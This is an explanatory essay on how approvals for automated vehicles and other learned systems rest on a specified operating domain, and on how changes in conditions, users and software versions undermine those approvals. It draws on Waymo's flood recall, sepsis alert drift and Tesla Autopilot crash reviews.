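# Keeping certified operating domains valid as the world, the users and the model change

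## What an operating domain is and what approval within it claims

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. It covers certain roads, weather, speeds and hours for an automated car, certain patients for a medical device, and certain tasks for a language model. Regulators and companies usually approve systems that learn from data only for a stated domain, and they base that approval on tests. Those tests cover one version of the system, in one period, with one pattern of use. All three change afterwards, so the tests may no longer support all of the original approval. Most of the practical experience comes from automated driving.

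On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The same day, Waymo narrowed the system's "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from times and places with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. Ordinary city streets stayed in the operating domain. Four days later, the company's safety board decided on a recall, which covered the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles.

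Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes another empty Waymo that got stuck on a flooded Atlanta road a month later, during storms on May 20. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out, and that such advisories were only one input to its weather monitoring. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main.

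California never excluded flooded roads from Waymo's approved domain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last approved in November 2025. It covers every type of road a ride-hailing car can reach, at every speed limit and hour of the day, in all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The document dates from August 2026, three months after the recall, and does not mention floods. Its freeway entry is now out of date, since *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that the DMV had banned Waymo from freeways by November 2026. A flooded fast road in Los Angeles can therefore be inside the domain the state approved but outside the one Waymo allows itself. Because the car has two approved domains, calling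 it "approved" is ambiguous unless the domain is specified.

### The SAE definition

Engineers call the designed domain the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2018), published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle designed to operate on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

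The idea of an operational design domain is slightly older than its name. The first edition of SAE J3016, issued in January 2014, referred to "driving modes", such as merging onto an expressway or driving slowly in a traffic jam. The 2016 edition made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many of those uses. In 2018 SAE advised against using "driving mode" for this purpose at all, because it was imprecise and too narrow to cover many relevant conditions. The latest edition, from 2021, is technically equivalent to ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ISO has marked for revision.

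A driving feature has exactly one operational design domain (ODD), however many variables define it, and the feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion at the same time. A feature designed for dry freeways in daylight is outside its ODD at dusk, even if the freeway is dry. Only levels 1 to 4 of driving automation have these limits. A level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could, so a robotaxi with a service area and a snow exclusion is level 4.

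The definition describes what the manufacturer intended and makes no claim of safety. SAE International states that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgment of performance. Other bodies have borrowed the term and strengthened it. California's regulation, as quoted by Waymo, refers to a domain in which the system is "designed to properly operate". ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for specifying these domains attribute by attribute, refers to conditions under which a system is designed to operate safely, and its introduction goes further, to conditions in which the system *can* drive safely. A claim that the system can drive safely, rather than that it was designed to, needs evidence that a definition cannot supply.

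### Designed, target and current domains

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was built for. ISO distinguishes this from the target operational domain, which is the conditions a customer, city or fleet operator wants covered and may differ from the ODD, and from the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the vehicle right now. However, FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, lists the other two terms as synonyms of the ODD.

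Most problems arise from mismatches between the designed domain (D), the target domain (T) and the conditions at a given moment (c). If T lies wholly inside D, the system should never meet anything it was not built for. If T extends beyond D, c will sooner or later fall outside D while the car is moving. This is a domain exit, and the car needs a safe way to respond. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering firm, describes D as design intent and T as deployment reality, and wants developers to define both.

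ISO's text is not entirely consistent about whether the target domain or the ODD is usually larger. It first describes the target domain as often larger, then says the ODD is expected to be larger for any system operating within a target domain, and finally allows for either. It is firmer that no written ODD will be exhaustive enough to cover everything that occurs in the real place. For example, Atlanta in storm season is a target domain that includes flash floods, whether or not the designers considered them.

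Even a carefully drafted list of conditions can be incomplete, because people write it from their own understanding of what varies. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the list then shapes data collection, testing and operational deployment. If the list omits standing water, the testers have no prompt to look for it, and the test results show no problem.

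### A certificate has five parts

A domain by itself makes no promise. The promise is in the certificate, an accepted claim about how rarely the system fails there. Written out in full, it might run like this: *version 12 of the driving software, on the streets of one named district when no water stands on them, fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips, at 95% confidence, provided that routes, hours and weather occur in the same proportions as in the tests and that technicians clean and calibrate the sensors on schedule.*

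The five parts are the system version v, the domain D, the failure bound p, the confidence 1 − α, and the assumptions about exposure Q and maintenance M. Exposure is how often each condition inside the domain comes up in actual use. Let f(v, Q, M) be the chance that version v fails on a trip under maintenance regime M, when the trip's conditions follow the mix Q and Q lies entirely inside D. The certificate is a claim that f(v, Q, M) is below p, with confidence 1 − α.

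If any one of these changes, the old evidence no longer proves the claim. Version 13 did not drive the test trips, and none of those trips went through a new suburb. If night trips double, the streets are the same but the average is over a different mix of trips. Even shrinking the domain can make the number wrong, since the rate in the part that remains can be much worse than the average over all conditions. A tighter bound or a higher confidence level requires more evidence than the tests provided. The only change that needs no new evidence is to claim less, because the same data will always support a looser bound at the same confidence.

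Version 13 may well be better than version 12, but nobody has shown yet that it meets the bound. The change leaves that claim unproved, which does not mean it is false. A claim can also turn out to be false without any change having broken it, though people tend to look for one. Waymo's recall covers systems produced from March 2022 to April 2026 and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. Any claim that these cars would reliably stop for water they could not cross would have been false from the beginning, even though it took a flood to reveal the defect.

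How much testing does such a bound need? Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failure at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. (The exact minimum for that bound is 2,995 trials.) A system that fails once in 1,000 trips on average would still complete 3,000 without a failure about 5% of the time, which is why the confidence is 95%. At 99% confidence, the same trials support a bound of only about 1 in 650. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the 95% bound to about 1 in 630.

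The result holds only for the version that ran the trials and the mix of conditions it met. It also depends heavily on the trials being independent. Three thousand trips around the same block on one dry afternoon provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trips across a city. A test without failures also reveals little about rare conditions. If a flooded road turns up once in 10,000 trips, a test of 3,000 trips has about a three in four chance of including none.

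The amount of testing required becomes prohibitive for serious harm. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million vehicle miles. To show by testing alone that a system does no worse, a developer needs to drive a single version some 300 million miles without a death. The count restarts with the next software release unless someone can argue that the earlier miles still apply.

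### The safety case

That is why nobody relies on counting alone. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The overall claim rests on narrower claims that together would establish it, and each of those rests on evidence such as test results, simulations, design analyses and records from the road. The argument includes its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

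Under guidance from the University of York, developers of an automated vehicle should demonstrate that it operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can reach that state by handing over to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. If their evidence is insufficient, the developers may have to restrict the conditions further.

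Waymo's flood incident fits this scheme fairly well. The software detected the water, by the company's account, but its response failed. Waymo then narrowed the domain, as the guidance provides. However, the new boundary depended partly on forecasts, and in Atlanta the forecasts came late.

A single failure can also affect a safety case much more than a failure bound. If a vehicle drives into a flooded road once in millions of trips, the average failure rate hardly changes. But the incident refutes the claim "the vehicle stops for water it cannot cross", and every conclusion that rested on that claim needs other support. The safety case therefore has to be maintained after the permit is granted. HORIBA MIRA calls for in-service monitoring to check the safety case's assumptions against what the vehicles actually encounter and to show where the case needs repair.

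### Two meanings of "certified"

Who has to accept the argument depends on the country. The European Union uses type approval, in which a manufacturer takes a new type of vehicle to a national approval authority before selling it. A technical service tests the type, and the authority grants or refuses approval. If it is approved, the manufacturer then declares that each car it builds conforms to the approved type. The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving builds on this process.

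American federal law requires no such approval before sale. The manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and then sells them. NHTSA reminds companies in its recall letters that selling a vehicle or piece of equipment that fails an applicable standard is illegal, but the agency checks compliance afterwards, through tests, investigations and recalls. So "certified" in Europe implies that an outside authority examined and accepted the vehicle type, while in the United States it means that the manufacturer has vouched for its own product.

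American certification can remain true even when a car drives into a flood. Waymo's recall filing leaves blank the fields for the federal standard that the product violated. The company instead reported a safety defect, which a manufacturer must act on whether or not a standard covers it. It described the narrower scope as an interim remedy. NHTSA recorded the remedy as not yet supplied and required an amended report.

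California adds its own approval step, which combines self-certification with state review. Manufacturers name the domain themselves and "certify," in the California DMV's word, that they meet the requirements. The DMV must then be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a permit. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides on paid passenger service. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the commission's staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area nearly nine months after the DMV had approved the area itself. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys. The staff set the protest aside without deciding whether that was likely, because the DMV is responsible for driving safety. Their approval covered how Waymo looks after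 its passengers and included no finding on how well the cars drive.

The rules also deliberately make it harder to expand a domain than to shrink one. Waymo must file an amended application and wait for the DMV's decision before enlarging its service area in California. It can shrink its domain without permission, which is why it could put flood-prone roads off limits on the day of the incident.

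## How the limits of a domain are specified

Engineers specify a domain as a list of attributes, each with a permitted range. The standard vocabulary for driving began with Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI) as PAS 1883. It contributed to the 2023 international standard, ISO 34503. The current British edition, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

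The vocabulary is a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers anything with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions, signs and roadworks. A lifting bridge counts as scenery because it moves but stays in one location. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed. Each branch divides further. Under "road surface", for instance, Khastgir's list separates flooded roadways, where more water arrives than the drains can carry, from standing water in a dip. A drafter working through the list would therefore find the hazard behind Waymo's flood recall.

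Under ISO rules, a domain that includes an attribute also includes everything beneath it in the hierarchy. A domain that includes "rain" therefore includes cloudbursts of more than 100 mm an hour. If a system can handle only light rain, its developer must limit the domain to rain below 2.5 mm an hour.

### A small domain written out

A domain for an imaginary city shuttle might look like this:

| Attribute | Branch | Permitted range |
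|---|---|---|
| Place | Scenery | Streets inside a mapped boundary around one district |
| Road type | Scenery | Local and distributor roads with limits up to 50 km/h |
| Standing water | Scenery | Up to 5 cm deep |
| Rain | Environment | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute |
| Light | Environment | Day and night; at night, only streets with working lamps |
| Own speed | Dynamic elements | Up to 50 km/h in dry weather, up to 30 km/h in rain |

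The shuttle is in its domain only while all six lines hold. The last line depends on the fourth, and Khastgir warns that simple checklists tend to leave out such dependencies. Prose descriptions can also omit details. One of the sample domains in the 2020 document comes from a trial in London's Olympic Park. Its checklist allows standing water at "small depths only", but the prose version allows standing water without giving a depth.

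A machine-readable format is meant to prevent such slips. ASAM (2025), an association that standardizes data formats for vehicle development, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD format in April 2025. Developers can store a domain as structured text, as a spreadsheet or in a language for test scenarios, and convert between these forms. An earlier ASAM concept paper describes a domain as working like a database query, in which a program takes a description of a situation and returns true or false. In one of the two notations the paper sketches, a ban on motorways in the rain reads "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain".

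Programs can compare a vehicle's domain with a city's. In ASAM's example, the city expects cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow, and the vehicle can handle none of them, so it is not allowed to drive itself there. The city also expects traffic at up to 60 km/h, while the vehicle's top speed is 50 km/h. The vehicle only has to cope with faster traffic, not match its speed, but a naive comparison would report this as a gap too. Comparisons must also account for differing definitions. Heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm an hour in Khastgir's suggested scale, but at 5 mm an hour with drops larger than 1 mm in an example from ASAM's paper.

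### Conditions that nobody listed

The shuttle's table does not mention roadworks, cyclists or fog. In the format described in OpenODD's concept paper, one setting for the whole file determines whether conditions left out, like these, are in the domain. Permissive mode includes them, and restrictive mode excludes them. An empty file therefore covers everything in the vocabulary in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode.

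Suppose a road crew closes a lane with cones for an afternoon. The vocabulary has an entry for roadworks, but the shuttle's developer did not use it. In permissive mode the closure is inside the domain, so the certificate covers it, and the developer needs evidence that the shuttle can handle cones, temporary signs and a shifted lane. Without that evidence, the certificate covers more than the tests support. In restrictive mode the closure is a domain exit, and the shuttle must stop or hand over whenever it meets cones, which in a large city may be every day. In either mode the shuttle must recognize the closure, which Waymo's cars failed to do on freeways in 2026.

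Under an ISO rule, once a drafter names a zone as an attribute, everything inside the zone belongs to the domain unless the drafter explicitly excludes it. The first line of the shuttle's table names a district, so this rule puts the closed lane inside the domain, but restrictive mode would put it outside. The document therefore has to state which rule prevails.

A traffic signal that has lost power is a harder case because Khastgir's vocabulary includes traffic lights but has no entry for one that is present but unlit. If the developer adds a line permitting traffic lights, a program checking the file will find a traffic light at the junction and return "inside" in both modes, because restrictive mode can forbid only what the vocabulary can express. A human reader may well conclude that the junction is outside the domain. ASAM recommends restrictive mode for the file as a whole and quotes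 a British scenario-catalogue project's reasoning that developers are unlikely to have designed the system specifically for a feature they did not foresee, so that feature should count as outside.

A power cut can darken every signal in a district at once. A fleet that treats dark signals as outside its domain would then have to stop all over the district within minutes, and cars stopped at junctions are also a hazard.

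Restrictive mode is still the better default for an approval, because it keeps conditions that nobody thought about out of the certificate. But it works well only if the drafters go through common events one by one and either test each event or accept that the vehicle will stop for it. They also have to add missing entries, such as "signal unlit", before software can apply the rule. Numerical limits belong in the file in either mode. A permissive file that leaves out lane width would allow lanes 1.5 m wide, and ASAM doubts that an ordinary-sized vehicle could use them.

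### Limits that the vehicle can measure

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute and asks drafters to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still within them. The shuttle's 5 cm limit on standing water doesn't meet the second condition. A camera image shows the surface of a puddle but not the road beneath, so water 3 cm deep and water 30 cm deep can look the same. If a permitted condition and a forbidden one produce identical readings, no rule based on those readings can separate them, so the shuttle will either drive into both puddles or stop for both.

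The depth limit can remain in the certificate as an assumption, like the assumption that technicians clean the sensors, but the shuttle cannot use it to decide when to stop. For that purpose, the developer has to replace it with a condition the shuttle can measure, such as "no visible water across the lane", which also rules out many streets with harmless puddles. Alternatively, the developer can rely on someone else to monitor the water. ISO lets a safety operator or dispatcher do the monitoring during trials, and Waymo relied partly on forecasts to keep its cars away from floods.

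Even rain, which has a good unit, is hard to specify. It varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires drafters to state the period and area over which they average it. A weather radar may report 2 mm an hour for a whole grid square while far heavier rain falls on the shuttle. Snow is harder to specify because the British scale grades it by how far a person can see. That measure applies directly only to sensors that use visible light and is a poor guide to how a radar will perform.

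### Ranges that hide a combination

Suppose the shuttle's developer now wants to permit roadworks. The team tests the shuttle near roadworks on dry afternoons. It has already tested the shuttle in rain by day and in darkness in dry weather, so it has evidence for every line of the table. But no one has driven the shuttle past roadworks on a rainy night, when wet asphalt reflects the work lamps and can hide temporary lane markings. If a regulator approves each range separately, the approval also covers this untested combination.

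Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, and a team that tests the ordinary case plus each condition on its own covers four of them. With ten conditions it covers 11 out of 1,024. Ordinary driving fills the gaps slowly. If 30% of trips take place at night, 10% in rain and 2% past roadworks, and the three are independent, about 1 trip in 1,700 combines them. By the rule of three, showing that the shuttle fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trips would take some 5 million trips in all, unless the team stages the combination. (Road crews often work at night, so the real combination may be less rare than this.)

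Khastgir warns developers to consider weather conditions together, such as heavy rain with strong wind. A drafter can also explicitly exclude a combination from the domain, such as roadworks in rain at night, but only if someone has thought of it. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a more systematic check. Engineers would describe the domain as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's motion, the motion of others and the surroundings. They would then count the data records that support each scenario and treat any scenario with none as a gap. The proposal is a doctoral research plan, and its planned trials on public driving datasets have not yet been run.

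### Deriving the domain from data

It is also possible to start from the combinations that have actually occurred. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, built a method that turns operating records into a domain. They work at the German Aerospace Center, and their main example is a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Each record is a point x whose coordinates are the operating parameters, such as altitude difference or speed. The method has six steps:

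1. Set some records aside at random for a later check.
2. Merge records that lie closer together than the recording equipment can resolve, so that a hundred copies of one state count once. Call the remaining records anchors.
3. Centre a bell-shaped curve on each anchor: aᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ). It equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The spread vᵢₖ depends on how near the closest other anchor is. Anchors in crowded regions get wide curves that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated anchors get narrow ones.
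4. Combine the curves into a single score, the affinity: A(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − aᵢ(x)). It comes close to 1 when x is very near one anchor or fairly near many.
5. If some records are known to lie outside the domain, find the one with the highest affinity and shrink the curve that contributes most to it. Repeat until all of them score below a chosen ceiling.
6. Score the records from step 1 and choose a threshold t so that no more than a chosen share ε of them fall below it. With 999 records and ε = 10%, t is the 100th lowest score.

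A condition x is in the domain if its score A(x) is at least the threshold t. Unlike a checklist, the score also shows how close a condition is to the edge of the domain, so it could trigger a warning before conditions leave the domain.

The same records always give the same domain, whatever their order. Step 5 always ends and excludes every record known to be outside the domain. Step 6 guarantees that a future record from the same source as the old ones has at most an ε chance of being wrongly placed outside. There is no such guarantee against the dangerous mistake, which is accepting a condition that does not belong. Christensen and colleagues prove that the mismatch between the derived and the true domain shrinks to zero as anchors accumulate, but their proof assumes that the anchors spread evenly over the true domain, which is rarely true of operating records.

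The aviation experiment used two simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system. The vertical version advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal version advises them to turn. The team had 622,110 anchors for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Earlier researchers had recorded the ranges each version covers, so the team could compare its results against them. The vertical version, for example, covers altitude differences up to 3,000 feet and the last 40 seconds before the aircraft are closest. The team then scored a million test points for each version, half spread evenly over slightly enlarged ranges and half scattered around the anchors.

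More than 99% of the points that the method accepted lay inside the written ranges. But with ε at 10%, it accepted only 59% of the vertical test points inside the ranges and 46% of the horizontal ones. It could reject so many because the 10% limit weights states by how often they occur in the records, and many of the test points lay in regions with no records. Some of these regions may be harmless, but an approval based on the written ranges would cover them all without any records to support it.

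A second experiment tested combinations of values. The team cut a hole in the vertical domain by excluding cases where the other aircraft is within 300 feet vertically and no more than 8 seconds from its closest point. Each of those values is in range by itself, and only the pair is excluded. A convex hull, the simplest boundary to draw around data, is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every anchor. It wrongly accepted 55% of fresh points from the hole. The new method accepted 4.2% without outside examples, and 0.55% after the team supplied the hole's own records as outside examples.

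More parameters make the task harder. On an artificial domain with five parameters and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points that it should have rejected. A threshold calibrated as in step 6 rejected at least 93% of such points across three artificial domains, including that one. The artificial tests used at most twelve parameters, and a full driving domain has many more attributes.

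The larger limitation is that a system's operating records may include unsafe conditions, so a dangerous state that crews often flew through would end up inside the domain derived from them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test what happens when conditions shift after the data are collected. They offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside limits written by experts.

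Christensen and colleagues compare their method with an earlier aviation method, which Kaakai and colleagues published in 2023. They say the earlier method also draws on data but assumes the form of the boundary in advance, so the engineers' judgment shapes the result more. They also say it lacks a representation that is independent of the order of the data and a formal way to compare two domains. These are a competitor's criticisms, and a boundary of a known form is clearly easier to inspect. An inspector can read and dispute "within 3,000 feet", but can hardly do the same with 622,110 overlapping curves. The most sensible approach is probably to have experts write the outer limits and use the data to find which parts of them lack support.

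### Can anyone specify the domain of a learned model?

Some engineers would object that trying to specify a learned model's domain is misconceived, because developers use learned models precisely where nobody can write down the rule. If someone could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, there would be no need to train a network on millions of images, and defining the images on which the network will work seems just as hopeless. Christensen and colleagues partly agree. They write that the ranges of some parameters are obvious, but that the way parameters affect one another can be almost impossible to define beforehand, especially where weather is involved.

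Engineers can specify a domain's limits in terms of place, speed, light and rain rather than pixels. These are properties of the vehicle and its surroundings, so engineers can state them without knowing how the neural network produces its outputs. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole aircraft or system and "operational design domain" for those of the learned component. It asks applicants to trace the component's parameters to those of the aircraft where they correspond.

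How much limits on system-level conditions, such as weather and road type, help depends on whether those conditions predict the model's mistakes. A limit on rain will prevent most failures of a network that fails mainly in heavy rain, but no limit on weather or road type will help if the network fails on a dry, bright street because of a picture on the side of a bus. Keeping a shuttle to 30 km/h still reduces the harm when its network is wrong. But the inputs that a given version of the model handles correctly, its model scope, can be much narrower than the written domain, and engineers have to test the model itself to find out.

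## How changes in the world and in the users undo a valid approval

The failure rate in a certificate is an average over everything the system meets in use. The weather, the roads and the users can all shift that average while the model stays the same and the system stays inside its domain. To see how, divide the domain into conditions, such as dry roads and heavy rain. Let q_c be the exposure to condition c, measured here as its share of all miles, and let r_c be the failure rate in that condition. The overall failure rate is

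R = Σ_c q_c × r_c,

where the shares q_c add up to 1.

Suppose an automated car fails once per million miles on dry roads and 20 times per million miles in heavy rain, and its domain includes both. If 5% of its miles are in heavy rain, its overall failure rate is R = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 failures per million miles. If the share of rain rises to 20%, R = 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 20 = 4.8. The rate is now about two and a half times as high, although the software hasn't changed and the car hasn't left its domain.

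A certified bound of fewer than 3 failures per million miles holds only while heavy rain makes up less than about 10.5% of the miles. A domain file that permits heavy rain does not contain this limit, so the certificate has to state it as an assumption about exposure. Whether the bound holds also depends on the averaging period. If a fleet drives equally far each month, with 20% of its miles in heavy rain for three months and none for the other nine, it averages 1.95 failures per million miles over the year. It therefore meets the yearly bound despite exceeding 3 failures per million miles during the three rainy months.

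Users affect these shares by deciding when and where to travel. If people who would walk on a dry evening call a car when it rains, the fleet will drive more miles in the rain than one would estimate from the weather records.

Crash rates for single conditions are hard to obtain from real crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes that initial reports had linked to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 145 of them, the car lost its grip on a slippery surface, such as a wet road. But the analysis does not give the number of miles driven with Autopilot on slippery roads, which is needed to tell how much more dangerous they were than dry ones.

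### Four kinds of change

The formula separates four ways in which a sound certificate can stop being true.

| Change | What moves in the formula | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new condition appears | An exposure rises from zero, and nobody has measured the failure rate | Covariate shift | Electric scooters arrive in a city |
| A known condition becomes more frequent | The exposures | Covariate shift | A wet winter |
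| The right response to a condition changes | The failure rate in that condition | Concept drift | A city lowers its default speed limit but leaves the street signs as they were |
| The model changes | The failure rates, possibly in every condition | Model update | A new software release |

Let x be an input to the model and y the correct answer. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the distribution of correct answers for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. Under concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies on monitoring learned models, call a change in P(x) "feature drift". They note that feature drift can be harmless, while concept drift usually makes a model perform worse and is harder to detect. How much old test evidence still applies after the model's weights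 change is a separate question.

When a known condition becomes more frequent, the old tests are still useful. If the testers recorded failures separately for each condition, they can recalculate R with the new exposures without more driving, but the result may be very imprecise. In 3 million test miles with 5% heavy rain, the car drives only 150,000 miles in rain and fails there about three times. Three failures give a 95% upper bound of about 52 per million miles, far above the true rate of 20. At 20% rain, the old data would therefore be compatible with an overall rate of around 11 per million miles.

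Reweighting cannot help with a new condition, because no rate has been measured for it. Under concept drift, reweighting is misleading, because the old tests scored the model against answers that are now wrong. For example, if the speed limit falls below 30 mph, a car that passed every old test by driving at 30 mph would now be speeding.

A higher failure rate within one condition does not prove concept drift, though. If storms become more violent, the average failure rate in "heavy rain" will rise even though the right way to drive in any given storm has not changed. Whether the rate within a condition rises in this way depends on how finely the engineers have divided the domain.

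An alert about changed inputs also doesn't show why they changed, however good the statistical test. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose younger customers suddenly view fewer pages, which triggers an alarm on a model that predicts which customers will leave. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers caused the change, the engineers only need to wait. If a competitor's sale changed how younger customers behave, the model needs retraining. Someone may also have changed a data format and corrupted the input.

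### Hospitals with new patients and new habits

The best-known clinical case involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff about patients who might be developing it. In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because it was producing too many false alerts. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 article by Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes the case.

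So covariate shift and concept drift happened together. More patients had fevers, and a fever was weaker evidence of the illness the model was meant to detect. Adjusting for the new mix of patients would have corrected only the covariate shift.

Wong and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in a 2021 study of 24 US hospitals. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study counted alerts rather than errors, and some of the extra alerts were probably right, because Covid-19 can cause sepsis. But staff still had more than twice as many alerts to check per patient.

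A change in clinical habits can have the same effect as a change in patients. Finlayson and colleagues list changes in behaviour as a cause of failure, alongside changes in technology and in the population. Suppose a model treats an order for a certain blood test as a warning sign because doctors order it only when they are worried. If the hospital makes the test routine, an order no longer means that a doctor is worried, but the model now scores every patient as high-risk even though they are no sicker than before.

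A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the drop is real, a hospital that switches off a faulty tool falls back on doctors who are worse at finding adenomas than they were before the tool arrived.

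### Drivers who stop supervising

Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Its crash rate therefore depends on how often the system makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver fails to correct it. If a system like this makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its driver misses 1% of them, there is one crash per million miles. If the developer then halves the number of mistakes to 50, but the driver relaxes because there are fewer of them and misses 3%, the crash rate rises to 1.5 per million miles.

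NHTSA's review of Tesla crashes suggests that many of the drivers were not paying attention. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it was ten seconds or more. In the 135 crashes where investigators could establish how the driver reacted, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

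These drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks, so the checks were a poor measure of attention. The design may also have discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering, because Autopilot switched its steering off when a driver tried to correct it by hand, whereas competitors' systems paused and then resumed. The regulator also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control.

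The crash review shows that inattentive drivers crashed, but not that attention falls as trust grows. To see that, researchers have to follow drivers over time, as Reagan and colleagues did in a 2021 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT. They lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. Drivers whose cars could steer within the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Only ten drivers had that feature, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect. A test that lasts an afternoon or uses professional test drivers will miss this effect.

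Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It promised to improve the controls and make it clearer which mode the car was in. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* agrees with Tesla that the controls and warnings had been insufficient, in some circumstances, for a system that needs constant supervision.

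On the same day, however, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites worrying results from its first tests of repaired cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts software installations and does not show whether drivers now watch the road. The complaint persisted in September 2026, when a House Democrat urged the agency to act on misuse of both Autopilot and Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving, as reported in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

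### Riders who fall asleep

Passengers who fall asleep in a robotaxi don't affect its driving, but they cause a problem if they don't get out when the trip ends. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes a man in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute ride had ended. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911.

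Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these passengers need transport to a hospital. Austin officials also said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but the companies do not publish figures, so a rate per trip can't be calculated.

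None of this would count as failure under a certificate based only on crashes. The calls take up ambulance crews who may be needed elsewhere. A taxi driver would have shaken the passenger awake, but a driving test would not cover that part of the job. Most of the calls concern people who are only tired or drunk. For the few who are ill, Waymo may be right that its cars can be safer than a car with a human driver, who may not know how to respond.

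The man in Los Angeles said the experience made him more likely to use Waymo. If others react the same way, handling sleeping passengers well will bring more of them.

### Models that change the behaviour they were tested on

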